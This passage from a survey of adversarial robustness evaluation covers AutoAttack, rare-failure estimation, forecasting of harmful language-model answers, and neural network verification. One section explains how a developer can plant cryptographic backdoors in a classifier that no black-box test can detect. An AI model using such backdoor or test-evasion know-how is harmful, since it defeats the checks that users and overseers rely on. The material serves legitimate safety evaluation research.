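After so many overturned claims, researchers wanted a standard test that didn't depend on how hard a defence's inventors had tried to break it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which users don't have to tune. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically and use different losses. One of these losses stays the same when all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 changes no labels, but it can make the network so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which makes other losses unreliable for finding errors. The third attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth doesn't use gradients, and instead tries random changes and keeps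 the ones that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight of them. In the most extreme case, the robust accuracy of a network for handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

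The table shows how much power can vary between the separate attacks. It gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that four of the networks still labelled correctly, with a budget of about 8/255.

| Network | No attack | Gradient, usual loss | Gradient, rescaling-proof loss | Smallest change | Random search | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on adversarial examples | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
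| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Defence A | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Defence B | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

Every image that Defence B labelled correctly had an error within the budget, but the gradient attack with the usual loss found one for only 4% of these images. A tester who thought there was a 50% chance that one of these images had such an error, and then ran only that attack and found nothing, should have lowered the probability to just 49%. On the network in the first row, the same attack found 98% of the errors that the four attacks found between them, so it makes little sense to call an attack powerful without naming the network.

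Even the combined attack can miss many errors. AutoAttack left the k-Winners-Take-All network with an accuracy of 18.50%, while a tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a similar network to almost zero. Tramèr and colleagues had already concluded that no automatic procedure can replace attacks designed for a particular defence. Croce and Hein likewise call AutoAttack a minimum test for every new defence. RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its ranking but also accepts results from tailored attacks.

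Attacks that follow gradients can also make networks look more robust than they are, even when those networks are more robust than ordinary ones. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, used the fact that many networks divide the input space into regions within which every score is a linear function of the image. A computer can calculate the nearest error within a single region exactly. Checking every region would find the nearest error overall, but there are far too many, so they checked 400 or 500, choosing new ones close to the nearest error found so far. For some networks trained against L-infinity changes, established attacks had greatly overestimated the L2 distance to the nearest error.

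### How robust the best networks are

Training on adversarial examples has held up better than other defences. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy for an early CIFAR-10 network trained this way, and two years later AutoAttack lowered the figure to 44.04%, a small drop compared with the collapse of k-Winners-Take-All. When several different searches agree to within a few points, that is decent evidence that few errors remain undiscovered, although all the searches could be missing the same ones.

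In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71% to 74%, for a budget of 8/255. Ordinary networks label nearly 100% of the unaltered images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million artificial images. They estimated from the trend that larger networks and more data would bring robust accuracy to about 90% at most. Some of the remaining 10% may not be errors, because people don't always give the altered images their original labels either. Progress seems to have been slow since then. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* took 98 robust networks for this budget from RobustBench, and the newest were from 2024.

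*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists AutoAttack results for 21 leading robust networks on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255. On a sample of 1,000 photographs, the best network labelled 79.7% correctly when they were unaltered and 62.3% under attack. AutoAttack therefore found a nearby error for more than a fifth of the photographs that this network had labelled correctly.

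### Planted errors that no efficient test can find

A classifier can have errors that no practical search will find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest developer can add a backdoor, a hidden way to change the classifier's answers, to any classifier. Someone with a secret key can then alter an image slightly and get a wrong label. Without the key, no test based on submitting images and checking the answers can distinguish the altered classifier from the original in a realistic amount of time.

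The method relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Roughly speaking, the altered classifier changes its answer when certain fine details of the image form a valid signature for the rest of it. Ordinary photographs and random noise practically never contain a valid signature, and an attacker can't approach one gradually, because a nearly correct signature fails just as a random one does. This is much like the earlier example in which someone marks a tiny share of all images as errors that nobody else can find, except that the developer needs only a short key instead of an impossibly long list.

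The proof assumes that no one can forge such signatures in practice, as most cryptographers believe. It also assumes that the tester can't read the classifier's internal numbers, which would reveal the check for signatures. For certain simpler learning methods, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who can read all those numbers and the training data.

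A failed search is therefore no evidence against a backdoor of this kind, because it has practically no power to detect one. But the theorem is about errors planted on purpose, so it gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces errors that are equally well hidden. The success of so many attacks suggests that most errors from ordinary training are fairly easy to find.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

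Attacks and training on adversarial examples usually cover only small neighbourhoods around photographs. Reznik and colleagues searched outside these neighbourhoods for images that two robust ImageNet networks classify differently, then asked people which network was right.

The researchers used four robust networks, which form six pairs, and eight classes, such as lion, tailed frog and race car. For each pair of networks, they tried to make images that one network would confidently classify as, say, a lion and the other as a race car. An image generator turned 130 numbers into a picture, and an evolutionary search repeatedly adjusted the numbers to make the networks disagree more strongly. The search didn't use gradients, so misleading gradients couldn't make it fail. The researchers kept three images for each pair of networks and each combination of classes, 1,008 in all. Sixty participants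 then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

| Whose choices match a participant's | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One of the four networks, on images made to divide it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| One of the four networks, on images made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, on all images | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| Another participant | 81.3% |

The four figures in the first row had to average about 50%. On every image, the two networks choose opposite labels and the participant chooses one of them, so exactly one network agrees with the participant. The average would be the same however good the networks were, so it doesn't show that they were guessing, and it isn't an error rate, even for this set of images.

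The individual figures could have been far from 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who saw the images the way one of the networks did, that network agreed with them 85.5–87.9% of the time. With the real participants, none of the four networks did clearly better than the others. All ten participants agreed on some images, so people saw something definite in them, but each network matched their judgments on these images only 45.3–54.5% of the time, about as often as the networks it was tested against.

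The 17 further networks are better evidence of a general difference between robust networks and people, because the researchers hadn't used them to make or choose the images. Their average agreement with a participant was 14 percentage points lower than the agreement between two participants. Networks with higher robust accuracy also didn't agree more closely with people. Still, the 67.3% agreement applies only to strange pictures on which other robust networks had already disagreed, and agreement on ordinary photographs could be much higher.

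The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the networks, because nobody searched for images on which two particular people disagree. If the researchers had kept only such images, those two people would also have averaged 50%. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people might have individual weaknesses of this kind, which are hard to search for.

### An exam made of known failures

Another way to find errors is to collect questions that models have already got wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this for models that take both text and images as input. They wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked five models each question four times and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They also wrote variants of each question, which had to make at least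 one model fail too. The final exam has 544 questions in groups of four, and 58% of them include a picture. It doesn't test small deliberate changes to images.

The five best of 18 models got 96–98% of the answers right on a single attempt, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 97.8%. Kelly and colleagues also asked each of the four questions in a group four times and counted how often a model got all 16 answers right. GPT-6.2 Astra did so for 92.4% of the groups. If its errors had been spread randomly across the questions, the figure would have been about 70%, so the model tends to fail the same few questions repeatedly. Different models often fail the same questions too, and in one group, 15 of the 18 failed the same one. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

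GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% error rate on these easy questions does not measure how often it gets easy questions wrong in ordinary use, because, as Kelly and colleagues warn, their questions are not a uniform sample of everyday ones. They also selected questions in people's favour, keeping a group only if at least three of four people had answered its original question correctly. People's accuracy on the original questions was 80.3% before this selection and a later quality check, and 90.8% on the questions that remained. The best models still did better, although the people had to work without calculators or other tools.

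How much the selection exaggerates the error rate depends on whether errors are random or consistent. Suppose models answer any question wrongly 1% of the time, at random. About 18% of questions would produce at least one error in 20 answers and enter the exam, but models would still get only 1% of them wrong when they tried again. Now suppose that models always fail one question in a hundred and never fail the others. The exam would then consist entirely of questions they always fail, and the error rate would be 100%. The repeated failures of GPT-6.2 Astra and the failures that models share suggest that the real exam lies somewhere between these extremes. Estimating an everyday error rate from its results would require knowing how much more likely each type of question is to appear in the exam than in ordinary use.

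## Estimating failure rates too small to count

When a computer generates a test full of failures, the tester can know exactly how over-represented each failure is and correct for it to estimate a tiny failure rate. Testers can also estimate such a rate in stages, or by extrapolating a trend from more common events.

### The cost of counting

If a failure has probability p, a tester who runs n independent trials will see about np failures, give or take √(np). To estimate p to within about 10%, the tester needs around 100 failures, which takes 100/p trials. Estimating a rate of one in 100,000 therefore takes ten million trials, and a rate ten times smaller takes ten times as many. Wang, Dong and colleagues consider ten million runs prohibitive even for a single image classifier in *SCARCE* (2026).

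If failures occur with probability p, a test with far fewer than 1/p trials will almost always find none. That result still gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but it can't distinguish a rate of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20, as Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

When failures are rare, a test may be too small to show whether a repair worked. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a language model to avoid a security flaw when it writes code for comparing passwords or other secrets. A test of 2,000 outputs typically found no flawed code either before or after the training. They needed a few hundred thousand outputs to confirm that the training had made the flaw rarer.

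### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws test inputs from a distribution Q in which failures are common, instead of the distribution P that the tester cares about. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely it was under P compared with Q. If a failing image is 1,000 times as likely under Q, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. In symbols, the failure rate under P is the average, over draws x from Q, of

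P(x)/Q(x) × (1 if x fails, 0 if it doesn't)

Suppose a tester makes noisy copies of a photograph by adding noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each value, and the boundary is flat and 0.475 from the photograph. About one copy in a million is then an error. If the tester instead centres the noise on the nearest point of the boundary, half of the copies are errors. To correct for this, each error is given a weight of at most about 0.000013, and the average weight over all copies, counting non-errors as zero, is one in a million. Estimating the rate to within 10% this way takes about 540 copies, compared with 100 million for direct counting.

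This works only if Q regularly produces samples in every region where failures are reasonably likely under P. Suppose a second region of errors, in the opposite direction and only 0.4 from the photograph, contains about 32 noisy copies in a million. The true error rate is then 33 in a million, but the shifted noise lands in the second region only about once in 10^18 draws. The tester will almost certainly get an estimate of one in a million, which is 33 times too low, and repeated runs will give similar estimates. The formula is still correct on average, because a draw that landed in the second region would count as more than ten trillion errors.

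Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on three small language models. They estimated how often a model would choose a given target token next after a prompt of random tokens (words or pieces of words). They first measured reference rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000 using 4.3 billion prompts, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model. The importance-sampling methods used the model's gradients to find prompts that made the target token more likely.

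The methods that search for failures gave better estimates than one that doesn't. That method splits the model's internal signals into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so n real samples give n² artificial ones. It treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this assumption leads mainly to overestimates for rare events. It also reports that importance sampling often finds no triggering prompt for the rarest targets, so its estimate drops to zero.

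Wu and Hilton describe an extreme case of this, in which a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, so importance sampling would return zero. Yet the rate is easy to estimate without finding one, since each code should come up about once in 2^256 inputs. Importance sampling would fail for the same reason on a planted backdoor that checks for a digital signature.

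In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model's random choices lead to a failure on a fixed prompt. They adjust a copy of the model until it fails often, sample from the copy and reweight the results. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million on the small model GPT-2, they needed only 128 samples per estimate after preparing the copy, and 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate.

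The weights are hard to control for long outputs because they multiply from token to token. If the copy makes each of 100 tokens in a failing output too unlikely by a factor of 1.1, that output gets a weight of about 14,000. Such outputs rarely appear in the sample, so the tester may see only moderate weights and think the estimate is reliable. Yang and colleagues warn that the tester can't use the observed weights to confirm that the copy covers other ways of failing. They guide the copy towards failure with a substitute score, and if this score misses a type of failure, the rest of the method can't recover it.

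### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates a tiny probability as a product of moderate ones. It requires a measure of how close each image is to being an error. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues calculate this measure by subtracting the network's score for the correct class from its highest score for any other class. An image is an error if the difference is zero or more.

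Suppose a tester draws 10,000 random images within the perturbation budget of a photograph and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. If the lowest of these scores is −8, about a tenth of all images within the budget score at least −8. The tester copies the 1,000 images until there are 10,000 again, then changes each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the budget or takes the score below −8. After enough steps, the copies are a new sample of images that score at least −8.

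The tester again keeps the best tenth, and perhaps the cutoff is now −6. Further rounds raise it to −4.5, −3, −1.5 and finally 0. The share of errors in the neighbourhood is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million, although the tester never had to measure a probability below one in ten. If every round produced an independent sample, the estimate would typically be within about 7% of the true share.

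Webb and colleagues often used 1,000 random steps per image in each round, which comes to 60 million runs of the network in this example. Estimating the share to within 10% by counting would take 100 million runs, so splitting saves little here. For a share of one in a trillion, splitting would take only twice as many rounds, while counting would take a million times as many runs.

The first test of the splitting method used a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Earlier work had checked 500 properties of this network exactly and found that 172 were violated by at least one input. Sampling ten billion random inputs per property found no violations for eight of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172, usually in about three seconds per property, and estimated a violation rate of zero for each of the other 328.

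They then estimated the share of an image's L-infinity neighbourhood that a network mislabels, which measures how rare its errors are near that image. For images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the estimated share fell smoothly as the neighbourhood shrank. Where errors were common enough to count directly, the estimates agreed closely with the counts.

In another experiment, Webb and colleagues followed 50 MNIST digits while training a network to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest share of errors they could estimate was e^−250, or about 10^−109. Training made errors rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3, errors started to become more common again after about 20 rounds.

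A digit can have a huge number of errors nearby even when its failure rate is at the floor. With a budget of 0.1, each pixel can take at least 26 values, so the neighbourhood contains at least 26^784, or about 10^1,109, images. An error share of 10^−109 would still mean about 10^1,000 errors, and only a certificate could rule them all out.

Splitting can miss a separate region of errors if the score doesn't rise on the way there. Suppose one region makes up a billionth of the neighbourhood, with scores that rise steadily towards it, while another makes up a millionth but is surrounded by low scores. The first 10,000 random images miss the isolated region 99% of the time. Later rounds won't find it either, because reaching it in small steps would mean passing through low-scoring images, which the tester has already excluded. The estimate is then about one in a billion, a thousand times too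 low. In the remaining 1% of runs, one image lands in the isolated region, its copies replace the other images, and the estimate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times too high. The average over many runs is still right.

Yang and colleagues found a similar problem with text. They tried a sampler that makes small local changes to a text, and it never produced the events with probabilities below about one in 100,000. They attribute this to isolated groups of texts that local changes rarely reach.

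Wang and colleagues' method, SCARCE, changes the score to a measure of how close an input is to known failures in a neural network's internal representation. On 100 MNIST digits with random changes, direct counting gave an average error rate of 0.403%, and the best versions of SCARCE gave between 0.402% and 0.403%. Ordinary splitting gave 0.96% because its threshold treated too many images as failures. Errors at an average rate of 0.4% are easy to count directly, so these results are weak evidence of how well SCARCE estimates much lower rates. The score also depends on labelled examples of failures, so it could rank a failure unlike any of them as safe.

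If SCARCE's assumptions hold, its estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times too high. SCARCE does not guarantee any limit on how far the estimate can be too low, which is the more dangerous mistake when deciding whether a system is safe.

### Extending a trend

Extreme-value theory describes the highest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of their distribution approaches one of three shapes. A tester can fit one of these shapes to the highest observed scores and extend it to estimate how high scores would go in a much larger sample.

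*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to requests for dangerous information. A language model's answers vary at random, so every request has some probability of getting a harmful answer, even if it got none in the test. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities, on a scale where the Gumbel distribution, one of the three shapes, has a straight tail.

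For example, suppose the worst request in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. These rates are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of requests grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst request in 10,000 succeeds about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the probability for the worst request among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. They tested forecasts for samples up to a thousand times as large as the original. Across their main tests of harmful requests, the method underestimated the probability for the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

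The extension assumes that the worst requests in the larger sample follow the same pattern as the ten in the test. If one request in 50,000 uses a quite different trick that nearly always works, a test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of including no such request. The other requests provide no information about how well that trick works, so the fitted line can't account for it.

Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate from a different trend. They compare a model's token probabilities before and after safety training, then reverse the change and push it further until failures are common. In their password example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at the setting they chose. The token probabilities of these failures also show how quickly the failure rate changes with the setting. Using the failure rate and slope from this one batch, they draw a straight line on a logarithmic scale to estimate the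 failure rate of the trained model.

They estimated rates down to about one in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled outputs and a larger number of unlabelled ones. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts. They used the same outputs for importance sampling, which did well when the amplified failures included the programs that the trained model wrote when it failed. In one task the amplified failures included almost none of these programs, and importance sampling gave only 1.3% of the true rate, while the straight line gave 131%. The straight line can also be badly wrong, because the trend may curve before it reaches the trained model. It gave 12% of the true rate in another task, and five times the true rate for an earlier stage of training in the first task.

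### The choice of distribution

A correct estimate still applies only to the distribution of changes that the tester chose. Suppose a network makes an error on a CIFAR-10 photograph whenever a change has at least a tenth of the effect of the worst possible change within a budget of eight brightness steps. If the network depends equally on all 3,072 values, and each value moves eight steps up or down at random, about one change in 66 million causes an error. If each value instead moves by any whole number of steps from −8 to 8, all equally likely, the rate is about one in 10^19. Only the distribution differs between the two tests, and in both cases someone who follows the gradient can cause an error by moving every value one step.

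For language models, the results depend on assumptions about users. Wang and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer by assuming that some share of users attack it with a known method. The attack succeeds 5–25% of the time, so if one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the overall rate is between 0.005% and 0.025%. At one in 100, the rate is ten times higher. Nobody measured this share. When the researchers switched to another style of attack, the error of their estimate rose to about 42% without recalibration, compared with 2.9% with it. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model.

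### Whether a tiny failure rate is good enough

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that the usual worst-case standard is too strict, because real-world inputs come from distributions that no adversary controls. They propose that a network should be robust with high probability instead. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) turn a similar idea into a training method in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They count an image as robust if the network correctly labels at least a chosen share, such as 99%, of randomly changed copies of it.

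Robey and colleagues argue that training on the worst changes to an image overcompensates for a few rare events and makes the network less accurate on ordinary images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same argument. Robey and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. The table gives the percentage of test images that met each standard.

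| Training | Correct when unaltered | Robust to 99% of random changes | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| On adversarial examples, most robust of five methods | 84.83 | 82.90 | 50.02 |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The method did best against random changes and kept nearly all of the ordinary network's accuracy. But an attacker could make the network wrong about almost every image.

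Robey and colleagues also proved that, in a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes, the extra error from requiring robustness to most changes shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, while the extra error from requiring robustness to every change does not. They see this as evidence that the worst-case standard is needlessly conservative. However, random changes in many dimensions hardly move an image towards the boundary, so the weaker standard adds little error partly because it requires little more than ordinary accuracy.

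The 99% standard also allows one random change in 100 to cause an error, which is far from a tiny failure rate. Webb and colleagues can estimate much lower rates, and they argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk. A carmaker, for instance, may only need to know that a failure is sufficiently improbable. This is reasonable when chance produces the inputs, but the tester still has to choose a realistic distribution. Rain, glare and a dirty lens don't change each pixel independently within a small limit, so even a very low failure rate under random pixel changes may be a poor guide to how a camera performs on the road.

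Webb and colleagues accept that when someone is searching for errors, the distance to the nearest one may matter more than how common errors are. Wu and Hilton likewise warn that an adversary can make rare inputs much more likely. But Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice.

When accidental errors are very rare, even a few attackers can cause most of the errors. Suppose random changes cause an error on one image in a billion, and one image in a million comes from attackers who succeed 99% of the time. The attackers then cause about 990 errors per billion images, compared with one from random changes. Making the accidental errors ten times rarer would reduce the total by less than 0.1%.

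## Proving that whole regions of images are free of errors

A certificate is a guarantee that a region of the input space contains no errors, not even ones too rare to estimate. A program called a verifier works out what the network could do anywhere in the region, instead of running the network on one image at a time. The verifier proves that the region contains no errors, finds an error, or runs out of time.

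### Bounding and splitting

Each neuron in a network multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights and adds the results. Many neurons then apply a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Given the lowest and highest values that a neuron can receive, a verifier can calculate limits on the neuron's output. It does this layer by layer until it has limits on the final scores. If the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case, the region contains no errors.

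Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, which can be anything from −1 to 1. One neuron outputs a, which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Another outputs b, which equals −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The correct label leads by 1.5 − a − b. Both a and b range from 0 to 1, but they can never both be 1. The two ranges alone don't rule that out, so they allow a lead as low as −0.5, which would be an error.

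The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, b is 0 and the lead is at least 0.5. If x is zero or less, a is 0 and the lead is again at least 0.5. Neither case contains an error, so the whole range is free of errors. If the limits for a case are still too loose, the verifier splits that case again.

With 300 ReLUs, there could be 2^300, or about 10^90, cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, one split often tightens the limits on many other neurons. After their program had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter limits often settled the rest. The program also avoided splits by letting a ReLU's input and output disagree for a while and trying to repair them. It split a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

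### Aircraft networks with five inputs

Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers were considering replacing a 2 GB table of advice with 45 networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The output is one of five instructions, from "clear of conflict" to "strong left".

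Earlier certification of such systems had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those encounters were drawn at random and none showed a fault, the rule of three would limit the fault rate to two in a million, but Katz and colleagues wanted to show that no faults exist. They wrote ten requirements as inequalities. One limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is at least 56,000 feet away and far slower. They proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in about four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. The requirement applies to about one part in 5,000 of the range of inputs, which is a very large share by the standards of image testing.

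Another requirement, which covered every possible input to one network, forbade strong turns when the aircraft are far apart vertically. The program ran out of time on it. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, took 0.37 seconds to find a violation of the requirement that covers every input.

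Some proofs also cover entire input spaces. Twelve of the contest problems concern small control systems with two to six inputs, and the verifier has to cover every state the system can be in. Three programs solved all twelve, proving six and finding violations in the other six.

### Why photographs are harder

If a network has only five inputs, a verifier can split the range of each input. Cutting each range into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, which a computer can check one by one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and cutting the range of each into just two pieces gives about 10^925 boxes, which is too many to check.

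Image classifiers also have no requirements like the aircraft ones to prove. "No strong turn at a large vertical separation" is easy to write as an inequality, but nobody can write "every picture of a frog" that way. Verifiers for images therefore start from one labelled photograph and check whether the network gives that label to every image within the perturbation budget. A successful check proves that there are no errors among those images, on the usual assumption that such small changes don't alter the correct label.

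Proofs that allow larger changes to the input take longer, because more neurons can be either active or inactive. Katz and colleagues needed six seconds to rule out errors around one input to an aircraft network for changes of up to 0.01, but four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

The table shows how much can be proved for photographs. Ladner and colleagues include results for networks trained specifically to make such proofs possible. These results come from running the verifier α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. All figures are percentages of the test images.

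| Photographs and L-infinity budget | Correct when unaltered | Proved free of errors | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |

Croce and colleagues point out that proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy and attacks give an upper bound. In the first row, the true robust accuracy on the test images is between 66.04% (if every undecided image has an error nearby) and 72.62% (if none does).

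The networks that allow these proofs are much less accurate. At 8/255, the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues still labelled about 74% of photographs correctly under attack. The provable network in the third row labels only 57% correctly without any attack, so it could not reach 74% even if the verifier had certified every photograph it labelled correctly. The difference between 74% and 35% therefore doesn't measure how many errors the attacks missed.

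Network size also matters, though a single limit is hard to give. For two networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million adjustable numbers, trained on CIFAR-100 photographs, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems in 100 seconds each. The contest's vision transformers have a more complicated design but only 68,000 to 76,000 adjustable numbers, and the same program proved 123 of their 200 problems at a budget of only 1/255. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That could be an advance, but the team that set these problems had removed nearly all the images with known errors, so false proofs would probably go unnoticed. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 problems for the contest's largest network, which had 138 million adjustable numbers, but some of those problems allow only one pixel to change.

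### Rounding errors and bugs

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0. Subtracting 100,000,000 before adding the 1 gives 1. Machines add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on two machines.

Floating-point error matters when the correct label's score is only slightly higher than another label's. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for images on which a verifier only just accepted a network as robust. They then found changes within the allowed limit that made the network give a wrong label when it was actually run. They also constructed networks whose weights caused a second verifier to reach false conclusions.

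Verifiers round their own calculations too. Katz and colleagues used rounding because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They rebuilt their equations whenever the accumulated error passed one in a million, but acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee a correct proof. Some newer programs account for rounding errors. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 contest, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

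Because some violations depend on rounding, the contest organisers rerun each reported violation with one fixed version of the software. If the violation holds exactly, it refutes any other program's proof. If it holds only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the program that reported it still gets its points, but the other program's proof stands. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that for inputs extremely close to a boundary, the result may still depend on how the computer does the arithmetic.

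Ordinary bugs are a more common problem. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect answer, counting both false proofs and reported violations that failed the check. α,β-CROWN gave one. Agate gave 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out violations. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, and its developers wrote it in two months with the AI tool Claude Code. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

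### Certificates from noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works for larger networks because it uses only the network's outputs, but it certifies a new classifier built from the network rather than the network itself. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to build this smoothed classifier from any existing one. To label an image, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common label.

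Suppose 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph get the label "panda". An attacker who moves the photograph by an L2 distance R moves the whole cloud of copies by R. The old and new clouds overlap, so the share labelled "panda" can fall only so far. It falls most if the errors all lie beyond a flat boundary and the attacker heads straight for it. Even then, "panda" keeps more than half of the votes as long as R is less than

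σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the noise level and p is the share of copies labelled "panda". With p = 99% and σ = 0.25, this radius is 0.58. The same formula appeared earlier as an upper limit on how far a typical noisy copy can be from an error of the original network. Here it is a lower limit on how far the photograph is from any change in the smoothed classifier's label.

The certificate depends on p, which a tester can only estimate by sampling, so *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes the guarantee as probabilistic. Suppose the network labels all 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph "panda", and the tester accepts a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The zero-failure bound is then 6.9/n, so p is at least 99.9931% and the radius is 3.81σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. This is the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at that confidence, however far away the photograph's nearest error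 is. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies per photograph, and 6σ would take seven billion.

The 0.1% chance of a false certificate applies to each photograph separately. A tester who certifies 10,000 photographs this way should expect up to ten false certificates and will not know which ones they are.

Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify that 49% of ImageNet photographs would be labelled correctly under any L2 change below 0.5. A change of about that size could move roughly 16,000 of a photograph's 150,528 values by one brightness step each. No other certified defence had been feasible on ImageNet at the time.

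The usual L-infinity budget is much harder to certify this way. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing gives guarantees only for L2 distances, although *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other types of noise and other shapes of region. If all 150,528 values move by four steps, the L2 distance is 6.1. Certifying that distance with 100,000 copies would require a noise level of at least 1.6, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, and that much noise would leave hardly anything of the photograph.

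Smoothing can also certify a region of errors. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* centres the region on an adversarial example and measures the attack's strength by the radius within which the smoothed network keeps the wrong label.

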